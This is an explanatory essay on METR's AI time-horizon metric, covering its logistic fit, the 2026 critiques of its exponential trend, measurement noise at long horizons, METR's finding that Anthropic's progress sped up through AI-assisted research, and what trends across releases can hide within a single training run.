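For the most advanced models, outsiders rarely see training curves or checkpoints. The best-known forecasts instead extrapolate across releases, using METR's time horizon. METR has a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays experts to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For each AI system, it then fits a curve for the chance $p$ of completing a task that takes a human $t$ minutes:

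$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a more capable system, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the right-hand side is zero, so $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$. This horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them.

On a logarithmic axis, horizons plotted against release dates lie close to a straight line. The slope depends on where the line starts, as METR (2026) found when it updated its estimates in January:

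| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The slope also depends on the tasks. With the previous task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR's update raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because the tasks changed. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

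### The critiques of 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the straight line by fitting a sigmoid to METR's data up to November 2025. They found that growth had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at its steepest point. The leading models METR had tested from around that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling between three and four hours.

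Later models have passed that ceiling. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was five hours. Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one, and their failed ceiling is an example of that fragility. METR says it doesn't fit a sigmoid for the same reason, because small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available.

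Their other argument has held up better. They prove that if capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own sigmoid, overall growth can look exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving. They suggest that reasoning models became the new source of growth in this way when progress in base models slowed. A smooth trend could consist of several separate surges.

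Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept the exponential growth but question what a doubling means. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in METR's formula with a flexible curve and refitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the human time barely predicted how hard a task was for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

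Where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, a small improvement in ability can multiply the horizon and look like a sudden leap. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the regular relationship between task length and difficulty should hold for tasks longer than today's, so a future leap or stall in the horizon might come from the tasks. When they plotted their estimate of each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the graph was almost identical to METR's original.

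Other objections concern the human completion times and the kind of work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if stronger experts attempted the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. That is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of ordinary office work, but it doesn't account for the growth in horizons.

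### The measurement since May 2026

By spring, the best models were solving too many of METR's hardest tasks for METR to estimate their time horizons precisely. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The model's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. At the rate of growth since 2023, the horizon should have risen from 6 hours to about 8 in that time. Eight hours is well inside the interval, so the apparent leap could be noise.

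On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In that range, the graph can't show whether a new model is on the trend or far above it.

METR revised the measurement in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A forecast based on automatically checked tasks may therefore not hold for skills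 that are harder to score.

### A departure from the trend

On a different measure, Anthropic's models did improve faster in 2026 than their earlier trend. METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Extrapolating the old rate over that year would have predicted about half the actual progress.

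Whether this was a jump or a change of pace depends on which models one counts. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that progress otherwise continued as before. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) The data from Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation, because growth stayed fast in them too. Someone who sees only the releases, like an evaluator who tests every 500 steps, has too few data points to easily tell a jump from a change of pace.

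METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

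Anthropic's position shifted during the year. In August it said it did not believe its models had yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to thezvi, Anthropic later reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. These accounts concern how quickly the company produces better models, which could increase whether skills arrive gradually or suddenly within each training run.

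### What a trend across releases can hide

METR's graph has one point for each model, measured after training, so it doesn't show how the horizon changed during training. For example, three models released 131 days apart might have horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours. The graph would have the same three points whether each model's horizon grew steadily throughout its training run or stayed flat for nine-tenths of the run and then doubled within a day.

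Developers smooth the graph further by choosing when to stop training. If a model hasn't yet acquired an important skill, the company can keep training it for another week, which is barely visible on a graph that covers seven years. The horizon also averages over more than 200 tasks, which can hide jumps on individual tasks.

METR's data suggest that single tasks are closer to all-or-nothing than the smooth trend implies. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the systems and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, repeated runs of one system on one task all had the same result 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the standard fit predicts, the figure would have been about 60%. One release can therefore reliably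 fail a task that the next reliably completes, even while the horizon moves smoothly. But the new model may have learned the task over thousands of training steps, so this isn't evidence of a jump during training.

To find out, a developer would have to measure the horizon at many checkpoints of a single run. METR's full evaluation takes about 1,000 attempts per model, so ten checkpoints would take about 10,000. A smaller set of tasks slightly too hard for the starting model would require fewer attempts, so the developer could test often enough to catch a rise that lasts 50 training steps.
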